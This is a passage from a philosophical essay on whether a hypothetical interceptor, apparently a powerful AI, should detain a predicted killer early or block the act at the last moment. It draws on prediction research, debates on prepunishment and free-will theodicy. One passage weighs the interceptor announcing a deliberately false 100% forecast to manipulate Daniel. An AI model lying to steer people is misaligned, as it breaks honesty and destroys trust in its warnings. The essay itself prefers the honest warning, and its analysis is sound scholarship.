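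More layers can also produce more mistakes. If any one of five layers can restrict a person, and each wrongly flags 1% of people independently, the system will restrict about 5% of harmless people. Restricting only people flagged by all five would nearly eliminate those mistakes, but if each layer independently catches 90% of people who would attempt the harm, the system would catch only 59% of them. Layers that block nothing except a harmful act avoid most of this trade-off, because the harmless people they wrongly flag lose so little.

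### Predicting suicide

In the worked example, predictions get much better as the act approaches, but real predictions improve less reliably. Researchers have spent decades trying to predict suicide and have compared predictions made at different lengths of time before the event, though suicide differs from Daniel's case because the person threatens only themselves.

Prediction studies usually report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to act has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't account for how rare the act is, so a method with a high AUC can still produce a huge number of false positives.

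*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), a meta-analysis by Franklin and colleagues, covered 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found prediction only slightly better than chance. It offers little evidence about the final days before an attempt because, according to *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking*, only 1% of its predictive analyses tested prediction less than 30 days ahead.

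Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017) tested whether accuracy improves as a suicide attempt approaches. They used the hospital records of 3,250 people who had attempted suicide and 1,917 who had injured themselves without a confirmed attempt. They trained eight sets of models, each on data that stopped at a different time, from 720 days before the attempt to 7 days before. The AUC rose from 0.80 at two years to 0.84 at one week. Over the same span, the number of people wrongly flagged in the comparison group fell from 891 to 550, but the number of attempters missed rose from 62 to 184.

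This improvement is modest, and part of it may not be real. Walsh and colleagues point out that the later models had more data, and that their models could predict fairly well who would attempt suicide but not when. They also used a machine-learning method, random forest, with a statistical correction for overfitting. *Evidence of Inflated Prediction Performance* shows, with a simulation and a real example, that this combination makes predictions look much more accurate than they are.

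Later work has been discouraging too. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and found the algorithms no better than older risk questionnaires. They also showed that a warning's reliability depends heavily on how common the outcome is. By their calculation, a warning that multiplied a person's odds by ten would be right 0.1% of the time for suicide in the general population over a year, but 66% of the time for repeated self-harm among people a hospital had already treated for it.

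Shorter time windows produce more false positives for each correct prediction. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) illustrate this in *Suicide risk assessment* with a model of patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital. They assume a method that catches 56% of those who will die by suicide and wrongly flags 21% of the others. For deaths within a year, the method produces about 77 false positives for each correct prediction. For a month the figure is about 220, for a week 660, and for a day 4,600. Someone who is flagged and dies three months from now counts as a false positive in a prediction about this week.

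These figures are compatible with the worked example because the two comparisons change different things. Teismann and colleagues shortened the period the method had to predict while keeping its accuracy fixed. In the worked example, the signal improved but the number of attempts stayed at ten. All ten attempts happened at about the same time, so the problem of short windows didn't arise.

If the ten attempts were instead spread over a month, using an hour-ahead signal would mean checking a million people 720 times. At 100 false alarms an hour, it would produce 72,000, compared with 10,000 from the month-ahead signal. Waiting reduces false alarms only if the false alarm rate per check falls faster than the chance of an attempt in the period each check covers. A raised gun probably meets that condition easily, but a bad mood or a visit to a gun shop may not.

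### Predicting violence

Tools for predicting violence over months and years are also moderately accurate. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, combined studies of people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. The tools they could pool had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.72 for violent reoffending. Predictions were no better for the first year than for one to five years or longer. The evidence is weak because 49 of the 50 studies had a high risk of bias.

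On psychiatric wards, nurses often assess the risk of violence over the next day. Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings*, examined 88,124 daily scores for 3,819 patients in Toronto. The scores had an AUC of 0.73, hardly better than the best long-range tools. An incident, which could include verbal aggression, followed only about 5% of the highest scores and 0.4% of low scores. High scores did indicate greater risk, but staff who acted on every one would act needlessly about nineteen times out of twenty.

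That figure may be too pessimistic. Staff gave unscheduled medication for agitation or aggression to 59% of patients with high scores, and they presumably talked to some of them or watched them more closely. Some apparent false positives may have been patients whom these measures calmed. Moscovici and colleagues could allow for the medication in their analysis but not for the other measures. An interceptor who detained Daniel would lose evidence in the same way.

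Some other short-range tools predict much better. *Predicting inpatient violence using an extended version of the Brøset-Violence-Checklist* combined a six-item checklist with the staff's own judgement to predict physical attacks. The AUC was 0.95 in the group used to develop the tool and 0.89 in a new group of 300 patients. *Instruments for Short‐Term (24 h) Violence Risk Assessment* describes a study of adolescents in which the original checklist had an AUC of 0.93. The checklist's items include irritability, verbal threats, physical threats and destructive behaviour. When a patient is already making threats, staff have evidence that did not exist a month earlier.

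This is probably the best empirical evidence that waiting helps, although it comes from comparing different patients, settings and definitions of violence. A fair test would compare predictions about the same people and the same acts made a year, a month, a day and an hour beforehand. Forecasts also don't necessarily improve near the event. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* reviews conflicting evidence about doctors' predictions of death, including a study in which their probability estimates became less accurate over the last 14 days of life.

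### Predicting choices from the brain

A superintelligence might look for Daniel's decision in his brain before it shows in his behaviour. Soon, Brass and colleagues, in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), asked people in a brain scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. Participants watched a stream of letters and reported which one was showing when they decided. In scans taken 7 seconds before the reported decision, a computer found patterns in the frontal cortex that distinguished left presses from right ones. Scanners pick up changes in blood flow, which lag behind brain activity, so the activity may have begun up to 10 seconds before the decision.

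The experiment became famous for predicting 10 seconds ahead, but its predictions were poor. In *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, Guggisberg and Mottaz (2013) put the accuracy at 55–60%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also describe an experiment in which researchers recorded individual neurons and predicted left or right with about 70% accuracy more than a second before people reported deciding. The two results suggest that prediction improves as a movement approaches, but the methods differed so much that the comparison is rough.

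Suppose a scan could distinguish attackers from everyone else with 60% accuracy in both groups. A positive result would multiply a person's odds of being an attacker by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If ten people in a million will attempt a harm, those with a positive scan would have a risk of about fifteen in a million. Even this example overstates what the experiment showed, because the experiment predicted which of two buttons people would press, not whether they would kill someone.

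The person may also still be able to override early brain activity. John-Dylan Haynes, who worked on the experiment, said in a press release on idw, a German science news service, that researchers still had to investigate whether people can reverse a decision their brain has prepared. Guggisberg and Mottaz suggest that the early signals may reflect someone consciously weighing the options before settling on one. If so, an interceptor that acted 10 seconds early would interrupt Daniel while he was still making up his mind.

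### Forecasting public events

AI systems now predict public events about as well as the best human forecasters, but predicting whether Daniel will shoot his brother is a different task. Much of the evidence about an election or a merger is public, and people have usually written a lot about it. Daniel's quarrel may have left no record outside two people's memories, and he may not have decided anything yet. He can also change his plans if he learns of the forecast.

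A system could have a good average score and still be unable to find the attackers. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. If ten people in a million will attempt a harm, a system could give every person a probability of one in 100,000. Its Brier score would be about 0.00001, which is almost perfect, but it would not have identified any of the attackers. Progress in forecasting public questions makes it more plausible that AI could become very good at predicting individuals, but it does not provide the false-positive rates that the argument for waiting depends on.

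### When the prediction is already certain

Suppose the interceptor knows on Monday that Daniel will pull the trigger on Friday unless something stops him. Nothing it sees on Wednesday or Thursday could change that belief, so watching him longer has no value as evidence, and the two sides of Good's inequality are equal.

If the late block is even slightly less reliable than detention, waiting now puts the brother at risk without sparing anyone harmless. With the reliabilities from the worked example, early detention is better if a killing is worse than about 111 detentions, and most people would think it is. At 99% certainty the threshold is 112, so the argument for waiting can fail even when the interceptor isn't perfectly certain.

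Even if the interceptor knows what Daniel will do if left alone, it may not know what would stop him, so it might still learn something useful by waiting a day to see whether he accepts mediation. If it already knows that too, waiting will teach it nothing relevant to the choice. A late block as reliable as detention would still spare Daniel several days in a cell, and he may have a moral claim to be left free until he acts. Both are reasons to wait, but neither depends on the interceptor learning anything between Monday and Friday.

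## Whether a person must be left the chance to change their mind

Even if the interceptor learns nothing by waiting until Friday, Daniel may be entitled to the days in between, because he could use them to change his mind. Philosophers have debated this entitlement mostly when discussing prepunishment, the practice of punishing someone for a crime before they commit it. Most find prepunishment repugnant but disagree about what is wrong with it.

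### Algy's speeding ticket

Christopher New started the debate in 1992 with *Time and Punishment*. In his example, quoted in Tomlin's *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?* (2015), a driver called Algy intends to break the speed limit on a remote Alaskan road at 10.31 tomorrow morning, and will do so. Algy and Ben, a traffic policeman, both know this. Algy radios Ben and offers to pay the fine before he speeds, provided Ben issues the ticket now. If Ben waits until afterwards, Algy will leave the country and never pay. In Futility Closet's short retelling, *Speeding Indeed* (2025), Ben writes tomorrow's date on the ticket, collects a cheque from Algy's wife and cashes it at once, and Algy speeds the next morning as predicted.

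New thinks that Ben does nothing wrong, even though Algy is innocent when he pays. Lake (2010), in *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment*, explains that New defends this by separating two rules. Nearly everyone accepts that it is wrong to punish someone for a crime he never commits, but Algy does commit his. A rule against punishing someone for a crime he has not committed yet would protect Algy, but New sees much less reason to accept it. He thinks people should be punished for their own offences, and that it makes no moral difference whether the punishment comes the day before or the day after. If Ben insisted on the usual order, Algy would escape punishment altogether. New also denies that Algy is buying permission to speed, since he has no contract with the police like the one a customer has with a shop. He suggests that people may refrain from prepunishment only because they can't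 foresee crimes well enough.

Algy's consent makes the case easier to accept than it should be. In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Kaiserman gives a version without it, in which Ben arrests Algy and makes him spend a night in prison against his will, knowing that it will be impossible to punish him justifiably afterwards. The next morning Ben releases Algy, who drives off and speeds.

### Smilansky's argument for waiting

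Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994 that punishing Algy early fails to respect him. His argument has four steps:

1. Until he speeds, Algy can still decide not to.
2. Respecting Algy as a moral agent means treating that decision as still open.
3. Punishing him for speeding treats the decision as already made.
4. Ben must therefore wait until Algy has sped before punishing him.

Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, quotes the central passage, in which Smilansky calls the time before the offence a "window of moral opportunity". Smilansky thought this window mattered even if Ben had no doubt about what Algy would do.

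Williams shows in *Beyond Minority Report* that Algy can still have a choice even if Ben knows he will speed. Nobody can know something false, so it is necessarily true that if Ben knows Algy will speed, then Algy will speed. It doesn't follow that Algy will necessarily speed. In the same way, a bachelor is necessarily unmarried, but any particular bachelor could have married. Ben's knowledge depends on what Algy will choose and doesn't force his choice, just as knowing that Algy sped yesterday wouldn't show that anyone forced him to.

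Kaiserman agrees that Algy can, in one ordinary sense, keep to the limit, but doubts that this protects him from punishment. Suppose a man who committed a crime last year has a time machine and could go back and prevent the crime, but never will. Nobody would think this unused ability makes it wrong to punish him, so Kaiserman asks why Algy's should make it wrong to punish Algy. The cases differ because the man with the time machine has already made the choice he would be punished for. New and Kaiserman would presumably reply that this is only a difference in timing, but that is the point in dispute.

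New replied in 1995 that if we know a person won't change her mind, giving her the opportunity "would have no point" (quoted in Milevski 2014, *The Utilitarian Justification of Prepunishment*). He compared Algy to Japanese kamikaze pilots in the Second World War. Commanders who knew that the pilots would complete their missions could have decorated them before take-off. New thought this would acknowledge the pilots' autonomy, and that early punishment could likewise acknowledge an offender's.

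However, a medal does the pilot no harm, and his commanders can take it back if he turns round, whereas Ben can't give Algy back a night in prison. New also assumes that a chance to change one's mind is valuable only if someone might take it. Election officials who knew for certain how a man would vote would still wrong him if they filled in his ballot, because the vote is his to cast. It may similarly matter that Algy himself decides whether he becomes an offender. This somewhat supports Smilansky, but less than the voting example suggests, because a voter is entitled to choose any candidate and Algy is not entitled to speed.

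It also matters whether punishment treats the decision as already made. On one common view, punishment expresses condemnation and aims to make offenders feel remorse. Wringe (2012) argues in *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism* that this explains why punishing people before they offend is wrong, since nobody can feel remorse for something they have not done. Kaiserman replies with the example of a speeder who realizes after his arrest that speeding is wrong. The speeder knows he will still do it one day when he is running late, and he sincerely regrets that.

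The reply works only for people who foresee their own offences. Lake points out that someone who neither intends nor expects to commit a crime could not understand the punishment. Daniel may be such a person on Monday, if he has not yet thought of killing his brother. New's reasoning might still allow the interceptor to punish him. Statman (1997), in *The time to punish and the problem of moral luck*, argues that New's position would ultimately permit punishing people before they form any wrongful intention, because a bad character would be enough to make them blameworthy.

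### Free will and perfect prediction

In *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007), Smilansky argued that compatibilists cannot use his own argument against New. Compatibilists think that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, meaning that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Traditionally, they also think that determinism makes no difference to morality. Smilansky imagined a world where determinism is true and people can predict crimes perfectly. Compatibilists would hold Algy responsible for speeding, but earlier causes would already guarantee that he would not change his mind, so they would have no principled reason to make Ben wait. Smilansky concluded that compatibilism conflicts with ordinary morality much more than its supporters admit.

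Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's alleged refutation of compatibilism*, replies that the problem comes from perfect prediction, not from determinism. Suppose nothing determines people's choices, and a police officer travels to the future, watches Smith commit a crime and comes back. The officer knows what Smith will freely choose, so waiting to see whether he changes his mind seems as pointless as it would if determinism were true.

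The example may be impossible. Wiśniewski (2009), in *Free Will and Preactions*, objects that if choices are undetermined, there is no future yet for the officer to visit. In discussing God's foreknowledge, Todd suggests in *Foreknowledge requires determinism* that nobody could infallibly foresee an act unless earlier causes determined it. But Lake gives compatibilists another answer to Smilansky. If Smilansky means that Algy *will* not change his mind, the same is true of anyone whose future acts someone knows. If he means that Algy *cannot*, many compatibilists would disagree, because they think a person can do whatever he would do if he chose to. Algy can change his mind in this sense even if determinism is true, and a compatibilist can say that respect requires Ben to leave him free to do so.

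On any of these theories, the interceptor still has to decide whether it is worth giving Daniel a chance to change his mind even though he won't take it, so it can decide what to do about him without first settling whether people have free will.

### How far the defences of prepunishment reach

Beebee also doubts that common sense rejects prepunishment. British law punishes conspiracy to murder and preparation for terrorism, and she thinks many people accept these laws because they prevent the murder or the attack. Greene develops the point with the example of John, whom detectives follow to his ex-wife's house and arrest as he approaches it with a gun in his hand. A court may convict him of attempted murder. Greene argues that courts sometimes punish people like John for what they would have done, and treat their intentions and preparations only as evidence that they would have done it.

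Another interpretation is that the court punishes John for having already taken a substantial step towards killing someone, with the intention of killing her. Greene thinks each interpretation fits some American laws. But under either, the court typically requires an intention and some preparation, and many American laws acquit a person who freely abandons the plan. These laws therefore offer little precedent for punishing Daniel on Monday.

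Kaiserman defends prepunishment more directly, by arguing that people can deserve things for what they are going to do. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission seems to deserve honours before he sets off. A security guard apologises before searching a bag, and if he then decides not to search it, the apology was unnecessary. In many countries, someone who learns that a supplier is going to break a contract can sue for damages before the delivery date.

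Tomlin distinguishes two ways of understanding such claims. On the first, Algy already deserves his punishment today because of what he will do tomorrow. On the second, he doesn't deserve it yet, and Ben does him an injustice that his crime later puts right, much as a customer who has paid in advance is out of pocket until the goods arrive. If Algy changes his mind, the second view implies that Ben has punished an innocent man and the injustice will never be put right.

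Kaiserman draws a deliberately narrow conclusion, that prepunishment is clearly defensible only if the authorities know that the crime will happen and that they won't be able to justifiably punish it afterwards. The first condition is hard to meet, because if Ben can lock Algy up overnight, he can usually hold him a day longer and prevent the crime. As long as Ben might do that, he can't know that Algy will speed. Kaiserman replies that prevention is sometimes disproportionate. If Algy will speed whenever he gets the opportunity, Ben could stop him only with life imprisonment or constant surveillance. Once Ben reasonably decides against both, he knows that Algy will speed.

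That answer works for speeding, which a society can tolerate to some extent, but not for Daniel, because an interceptor that could jam his gun would have no good reason to let him kill his brother. If it jams the gun, there is no murder to punish him for, in advance or afterwards, so the defences of prepunishment do not show that the interceptor may lock him up. Locking him up would need a different justification, based on the harm it prevents.

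### From punishing to preventing

Several of these philosophers treat prevention separately from punishment. Lake thinks that respect forbids punishing a future criminal but doesn't require us to let the crime happen, and that we should prevent it if we can. Milevski says that a measure which completely prevents a crime can't be punishment for it. Smilansky concludes only that *punishment* must wait, which doesn't by itself show that Daniel must stay free. How much of Smilansky's argument applies to prevention depends on what the interceptor does to Daniel.

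| What the interceptor does | What this implies about Daniel | What he loses |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes him on Monday | He deserves blame for killing his brother | His liberty and his good name |
| Detains him until Saturday | He is too dangerous to be free this week | His liberty, and the chance to hold back on Friday |
| Takes his gun on Tuesday | He is too dangerous to have a gun | The gun and its lawful uses |
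| Jams the gun as he pulls the trigger | He is firing at his brother now | The effect of that shot |

Detention need not express blame. Health authorities quarantine people who have done nothing wrong, and can treat them courteously. Williams similarly argues that someone who thinks people should get what they deserve can accept detaining a predicted offender as prevention, but should insist on compensating him and on releasing him once the time of the predicted crime has passed.

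But detention is no easier on the person held when it is called prevention instead of punishment. Other writers argue against retribution on the principle that nobody should inflict serious harm without a highly credible moral argument. Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, extends this principle to people held only to stop them doing harm. Detention also differs from quarantine in a way that matters to Smilansky's argument, because Daniel can decide not to shoot, whereas a patient can't decide not to be infectious. If Daniel gave up the plan in his cell on Wednesday, he would still be there on Friday. An interceptor could reduce this problem by releasing him as soon as he gave up the plan, if it could detect that he had.

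Taking the gun interferes much less, since Daniel can still make peace with his brother or look for a knife. Jamming the gun at the final act leaves him all the time Smilansky says he must have to change his mind, provided the interceptor acts only after his point of no return. In the laboratory, that point came about a fifth of a second before a movement. Last-moment interception is the only one of the four options that fully meets Smilansky's demand.

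Daniel's brother also has a claim to protection, whereas Algy's case has no potential victim. If Ben waits in Algy's case, the worst result is an unpaid fine. If Daniel is certain to try to shoot his brother, waiting raises the brother's chance of being shot from 0.1% to 1%, using the figures from the earlier example. Daniel's claim to a chance to change his mind seems too weak to justify that increase if he will not take the chance. If blocking Daniel at the last moment were as reliable as detaining him, even a weak claim would be enough to justify waiting.

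The claim is stronger when the prediction is uncertain. Some people in Daniel's position would stop, and dangerous intentions can pass quickly, as many suicidal ones do. Detaining the people who would have stopped takes away their chance to change their minds.

### Telling Daniel about the prediction

The interceptor could also tell Daniel on Monday what it expects him to do. This would treat him as someone who can respond to reasons, and it would give him several days to see a mediator or leave his gun with a friend. But it might make him hide his plans or act sooner.

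Williams considers whether telling a man that he will commit a crime treats him as though he had no choice. Strictly, it does not, because a correct prediction leaves the choice open, but Williams admits that an ordinary citizen is unlikely to appreciate such a sophisticated point. Saying "You will probably shoot your brother unless something changes" could help, because it sounds more like a warning and less like a verdict than "You will shoot your brother on Friday."

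The second wording is also more accurate. In Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, police arrest people for murders that three mutants predict they will commit. Greene points out that because these murders never happen, the mutants are predicting what would happen if nobody intervened, rather than seeing the future. An interceptor deciding what to do about Daniel needs a separate prediction for each option, including saying nothing, warning him and detaining him.

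An official who punishes someone for a predicted crime, and looks only at what happens next, could cause the crime and take it as proof that the prediction was right. Kaiserman imagines an official, Jim, who locks up Rosie for an assault she will commit in the future. She is so angry at the injustice that she assaults him when she gets out. If Jim looked only at what happened, he would think the prediction had justified the punishment. Wiśniewski imagines a computer that could reveal the error by simulating the same history without the punishment. Smilansky avoids the problem by narrowing his claim. *Why Compatibilists cannot resist Prepunishment* (Shatsky, 2013) reports that he later confined it to offenders who will commit the crime whether or not anyone punishes them first.

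A warning can make a forecast wrong even when nobody is angry. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Daniel will shoot if he hears nothing, and that hearing a forecast lowers the chance by seven percentage points for every ten in the forecast. If the interceptor tells him 90%, the real chance falls to 27%. A forecast q is accurate after he has heard it only if

0.9 − 0.7q = q

This gives a q of about 53%, which an interceptor aiming only for accuracy would announce. One aiming only to protect the brother would announce 100%, which is false but lowers the real chance to 20%. An interceptor could instead tell Daniel that without this warning, the chance would have been 90%. That is true however he reacts, and if it alarms him as much as a plain forecast of 90% would, the chance still falls to 27%. The brother is slightly less safe than he would be with the lie, but Daniel gets an honest warning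 and has a reason to believe the next one.

The warning must also come while Daniel can still act on it. In *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, Greene (2021) imagines a company that lets its employees take their own pay from the vault on Fridays. Each Monday it fires anyone it predicts would steal if allowed to stay. By Friday the firings are over, so employees in the vault have no reason to fear them. An employee who would have stayed honest only out of fear of being caught is therefore likely to lose his job on Monday. If the company announces the policy before making its predictions, he can resign, come to care more about honesty, or arrange never to be alone in the vault.

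The same applies if the interceptor warns Daniel and detains him in the same hour, because he has no chance to act on the warning. If it leaves him free and keeps updating its predictions, he can respond. Suppose he gives his gun to a friend on Wednesday and calls his brother. Monday's prediction may still have been right about what he would have done without the warning, but the interceptor no longer has a reason to act on it.

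## Whether people are free if their harmful acts always fail

If Daniel keeps his gun and the interceptor waits until Friday, Daniel decides whether to shoot but not whether his brother dies. One could think this leaves him completely free, or only as free as a child with a toy gun. Philosophers of religion have argued about such an arrangement, with God as the interceptor, for nearly fifty years.

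The debate starts from the free will defence, which tries to explain why a good and all-powerful God would allow people to do evil. It holds that a free choice between good and evil is worth the risk of evil, and that even God cannot give people this choice and also guarantee that they choose well.

### Boër's coincidences

The free will defence may explain why God would let Daniel choose to shoot, but it doesn't obviously explain why God would let the bullet hit anyone. Steven Boër raised this problem in *The Irrelevance of the Free Will Defence* (1978). According to *Is the Free Will Defence Irrelevant?* (Dilley, 1982), Boër proposed that God could let people choose freely and then use "coincidence miracles" to prevent the evil they intended. For Daniel, this might be a dud cartridge or a burst tyre on the way across town. Boër thought that free will requires the ability to choose, not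 the ability to succeed, so God could spoil the shot without intruding on Daniel's will as long as Daniel was free to try.

People often fail at things they freely attempt. A footballer who takes a poor penalty still takes it freely, and a goalkeeper who saves it doesn't interfere with anyone's will. But some penalties go in, and if a footballer knew that none ever could, it isn't clear that he could seriously try to score.

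Coughlan replied to Boër's article in *Moral evil without consequences?* (1979). Dilley also replied, and named the proposal the "Boër reform". A later article, *In Defence of Free Will Theodicy* (1987), argues that the case for calling the free will defence irrelevant faces a dilemma. One possible dilemma concerns whether people would notice the coincidences. If they did, they would learn that harmful acts never work, and they might no longer be able to make a real choice between good and evil. If they never noticed, God would have to be hiding the pattern from them, which looks like deception.

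### Stalin in a playpen

David Lewis (1993), an atheist, wanted to see how far the free will defence could go. In *Evil for freedom's sake?*, he imagined God putting Stalin in a playpen, so that nothing Stalin did ever caused harm. Stalin need not know about it, and his intentions and actions could be just as wicked as they really were.

The example is a problem for a definition by Alvin Plantinga, the best-known modern proponent of the free will defence. Plantinga called freedom significant if it concerns an action that is morally right or wrong, which excludes choosing a breakfast cereal. Lewis thought this too weak. Many Christians believe that thoughts can be wicked, so God could give people plenty of significant freedom in Plantinga's sense by leaving their thoughts free while rigidly controlling their behaviour. Lewis argued that, to explain why God let the real Stalin do real harm,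 the defence must add that freedom is more significant when more depends on it. The well-being of millions depended on the real Stalin's choices, whereas hardly anything would depend on his choices in the playpen.

Lewis applied this reasoning to a prisoner in the Gulag who prays for rescue. God refuses, because a rescue would make Stalin's choice less significant. God can't even stand by, ready to free the prisoner if Stalin doesn't, since Stalin would then no longer decide the prisoner's fate. An interceptor stands by in just this way. Lewis was undecided about whether God's answer was monstrous.

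Lewis also asked why human beings shouldn't leave victims to their fate to preserve the wrongdoer's significant freedom. He thought two answers succeeded. The first is that rescuers have significant freedom of their own and must decide how to use it. The second, which the philosopher John Bishop suggested to him, is that human rescuers are fallible, so the wrongdoer's choices still matter. But Lewis could not explain why people who rescue a victim give the wrongdoer's significant freedom no weight at all, rather than treating it as a real but smaller good that the victim's life outweighs.

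Bishop's answer would also apply to a fallible interceptor. In the earlier example, the late block failed one time in a hundred, so pulling the trigger could still raise Daniel's brother's chance of death by about one percentage point. Suppose an engineer could cut the failure rate to one in ten thousand. Hardly anyone would object that this would make Daniel's choice less significant. Lewis seems right that we give this loss of significance no weight, even if the reason is unclear.

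The playpen problem weakens one argument for waiting, because the freedom to attempt a murder that can't succeed may not be worth much. But it doesn't support acting early. If the interceptor detains Daniel on Monday, Daniel's choices still don't affect whether his brother lives, and he also loses the chance to choose whether to attempt the murder.

Waiting also preserves other freedoms. Lewis observed that a choice can be momentous without being between good and evil. He imagined that dirt had turned a splendid painting into a different but equally splendid one, and asked whether its owner should have it cleaned. Daniel might have to decide this week whether to take a job abroad or ask someone to marry him. Those choices matter even if no gun will ever fire at his brother, and he could make few of them from a cell.

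### Stopping only the final stage

In *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019), James Sterba describes a policy very close to last-moment interception. He argues that a good God would leave wrongdoers free to imagine a terrible act, intend it and take the first steps. God would step in only at the final stage, for example just before a torturer begins, and only if the consequences would be significantly evil. Since such consequences happen all the time, Sterba concludes that no good and all-powerful God exists.

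Sterba's model is an ideally just and powerful state. Leon explains in *Review of James Sterba, Is a Good God Logically Possible?* that such a state would let people commit minor wrongs, such as jumping the queue for concert tickets, but would stop them from carrying out a brutal assault. It would restrict attackers to protect their victims' freedom. Leon quotes Sterba calling the attackers' freedom "a freedom no one should have".

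This suggests a possible answer to Lewis. If nobody should have the freedom to kill, a rescuer has nothing to weigh against the victim's life. A defender of Lewis's God would reply that this freedom is valuable even when people misuse it. In that phrase, Sterba denies this without refuting it. Still, Sterba's view fits much better with how people think about rescues.

Sterba adds that wrongdoers who later repent would prefer that God had prevented the harm. If the gun fails on Friday and Daniel is ashamed by Sunday, he will probably be grateful. He might be grateful for detention too, but only if he believed he would have fired. If he is released from a cell on Saturday, he can easily tell himself he would never have gone through with it.

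Critics object that this policy would leave people with "toy freedom". They argue that people who can't do serious harm are diminished as moral agents and have too little opportunity to develop their characters. Sterba replies that this is a false choice between toy freedom and unlimited freedom. Leon explains the reply with a case in which people have learned that God prevents the worst crimes, and you see someone drive off with an abducted child. You can expect God to intervene soon, perhaps by having a police officer stop the car for a broken tail light, but if you act first, you can spare the child the terror of the abduction. Late intervention therefore leaves bystanders with something important to do, but only because the child may suffer before the rescue, which is a serious drawback of waiting.

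In *On James Sterba's Refutation of Theistic Arguments to Justify Suffering*, Reichenbach (2021) doubts that the policy could remain limited. He argues that people judge how bad a harm is partly by comparing it with other harms. Level 8 pain on a ten-point scale is terrible in a world where pains usually reach level 3, but level 1 might seem terrible in a world without pain. If God removed the worst evils, the next worst would become the significant ones, and Sterba's principles would require God to remove those as well. Reichenbach quotes Sterba's answer that a general attempt to prevent lesser evils would interfere with people's significant freedoms.

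An interceptor could largely avoid Reichenbach's problem by stopping only a fixed list of acts, such as killing and torture, instead of whatever harm is the worst remaining. People in places where murder is very rare don't regard stealing a bicycle as a kind of murder. People might well want to lengthen the list, but they would have to decide to do so.

### Swinburne's case for serious responsibility

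Richard Swinburne, who debated Sterba in a 2024 book they wrote together, thinks it is good for people to have the power to do each other serious harm. In *Why a Christian God would permit so much human suffering* (2025), he calls people who can make the world better or worse "mini-creators". Parents, for instance, can neglect their children or take great trouble to make them happy. Swinburne thinks it is a great good that parents can freely choose to show love when it is difficult.

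Swinburne argues in *Providence And The Problem Of Evil* (1998) that God can't give people responsibility for each other and also protect everyone from its misuse. Logically, the more responsibility people have, the worse the consequences God allows their bad choices to have. Slightly reducing the risk of suffering from human actions also slightly reduces freedom and responsibility. *Swinburne's response to the problem of evil* quotes him as saying that people in a world where they could help but not harm each other would have "only very limited responsibility for each other".

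Swinburne also values free choices because they form character. Doing a good or bad act strengthens the desire to do similar ones. Intercepting a harm at the last moment need not interfere with this. If Daniel pulls the trigger believing that the gun will fire, the choice presumably hardens him as much as a successful shot would. If he lowers the gun, he becomes a little more likely to control himself next time.

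The claim about responsibility is harder to answer, but by Swinburne's own account responsibility comes in degrees. An interceptor that blocked every unkindness would leave parents with very little responsibility for their children, but one that blocked only killing and torture would still leave them free to neglect their children, lie to them or break promises. Swinburne could say that people had lost something, but most of what he values about family life would remain.

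Swinburne also holds that victims benefit by being of use to others, since their suffering makes other people's serious choices possible. In *God, Moral Requirements, and the Limits of Freedom* (2021), Laura Ekstrom finds this morally abhorrent when he applies it to torture, sexual abuse and slavery. Daniel's brother would hardly think he had benefited because his death made Daniel's choice more serious.

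### Hidden and known interception

Daniel may not know that the interceptor exists. If he knows that it exists and never fails, it is doubtful whether he can still seriously intend to kill his brother.

In *The possibility of a free-will defence for the problem of natural evil*, Mawson (2004) thinks a person would obviously not be free to murder if God prevented the thought of murder from ever occurring to him. He thinks it may be equally obvious that the person would not be free if God allowed the thought but frustrated every attempt, for instance by turning his knife into harmless jelly before it reached its target. Boër could accept that this person isn't free to murder, since murder requires a death, but the person might still be free to choose murder and attempt it.

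Mawson also argues that nobody can intend to harm a person by some action without thinking that the action makes harm at least slightly more likely than benefit. If so, people who know that their harmful acts always fail may not even be able to attempt harm. If Daniel knows that every knife turns to jelly, he can wave one at his brother in a rage, but he can't intend to kill him with it.

| What Daniel believes about his gun | Can he intend to kill with it? | What he does if he puts it down |
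|---|---|---|
| It will fire | Yes | He spares his brother |
| It will almost certainly fail, but it might fire | Yes, as a long shot | He gives up a small chance of killing his brother |
| It cannot fire at a person | No | He puts down a useless object |

If an interceptor failed one time in a hundred and Daniel knew this, he would be in the middle row. A furious man might well take that chance, since people buy lottery tickets at far worse odds. Fallibility therefore preserves a real choice between good and evil, but it does so by putting his brother at risk.

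A person can also seriously try to kill without having seen any method succeed. Mawson imagines a man who has never heard of poisoning but wonders whether some substances are deadly. Each morning he dissolves a different one from his kitchen in a woman's drink, hoping it will kill her. He intends to kill her from the first morning, because he thinks one of the substances might work. Similarly, if Daniel's gun fails and he blames bad luck, he can seriously try again with a knife. He loses the ability to intend murder only when he is convinced that nothing will work.

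Most people would probably become convinced fairly soon that harmful acts always fail. One dud cartridge looks like luck. But if half of all serious murder attempts would fail anyway, ten failures in a row would happen by chance about once in a thousand times, and twenty about once in a million. The police in any large city would notice a year without a murder. Mawson discusses similar reasoning about a different imaginary world, in which nobody ever comes to harm by accident. Its inhabitants would find their safety suspicious and conclude that some powerful being had arranged it.

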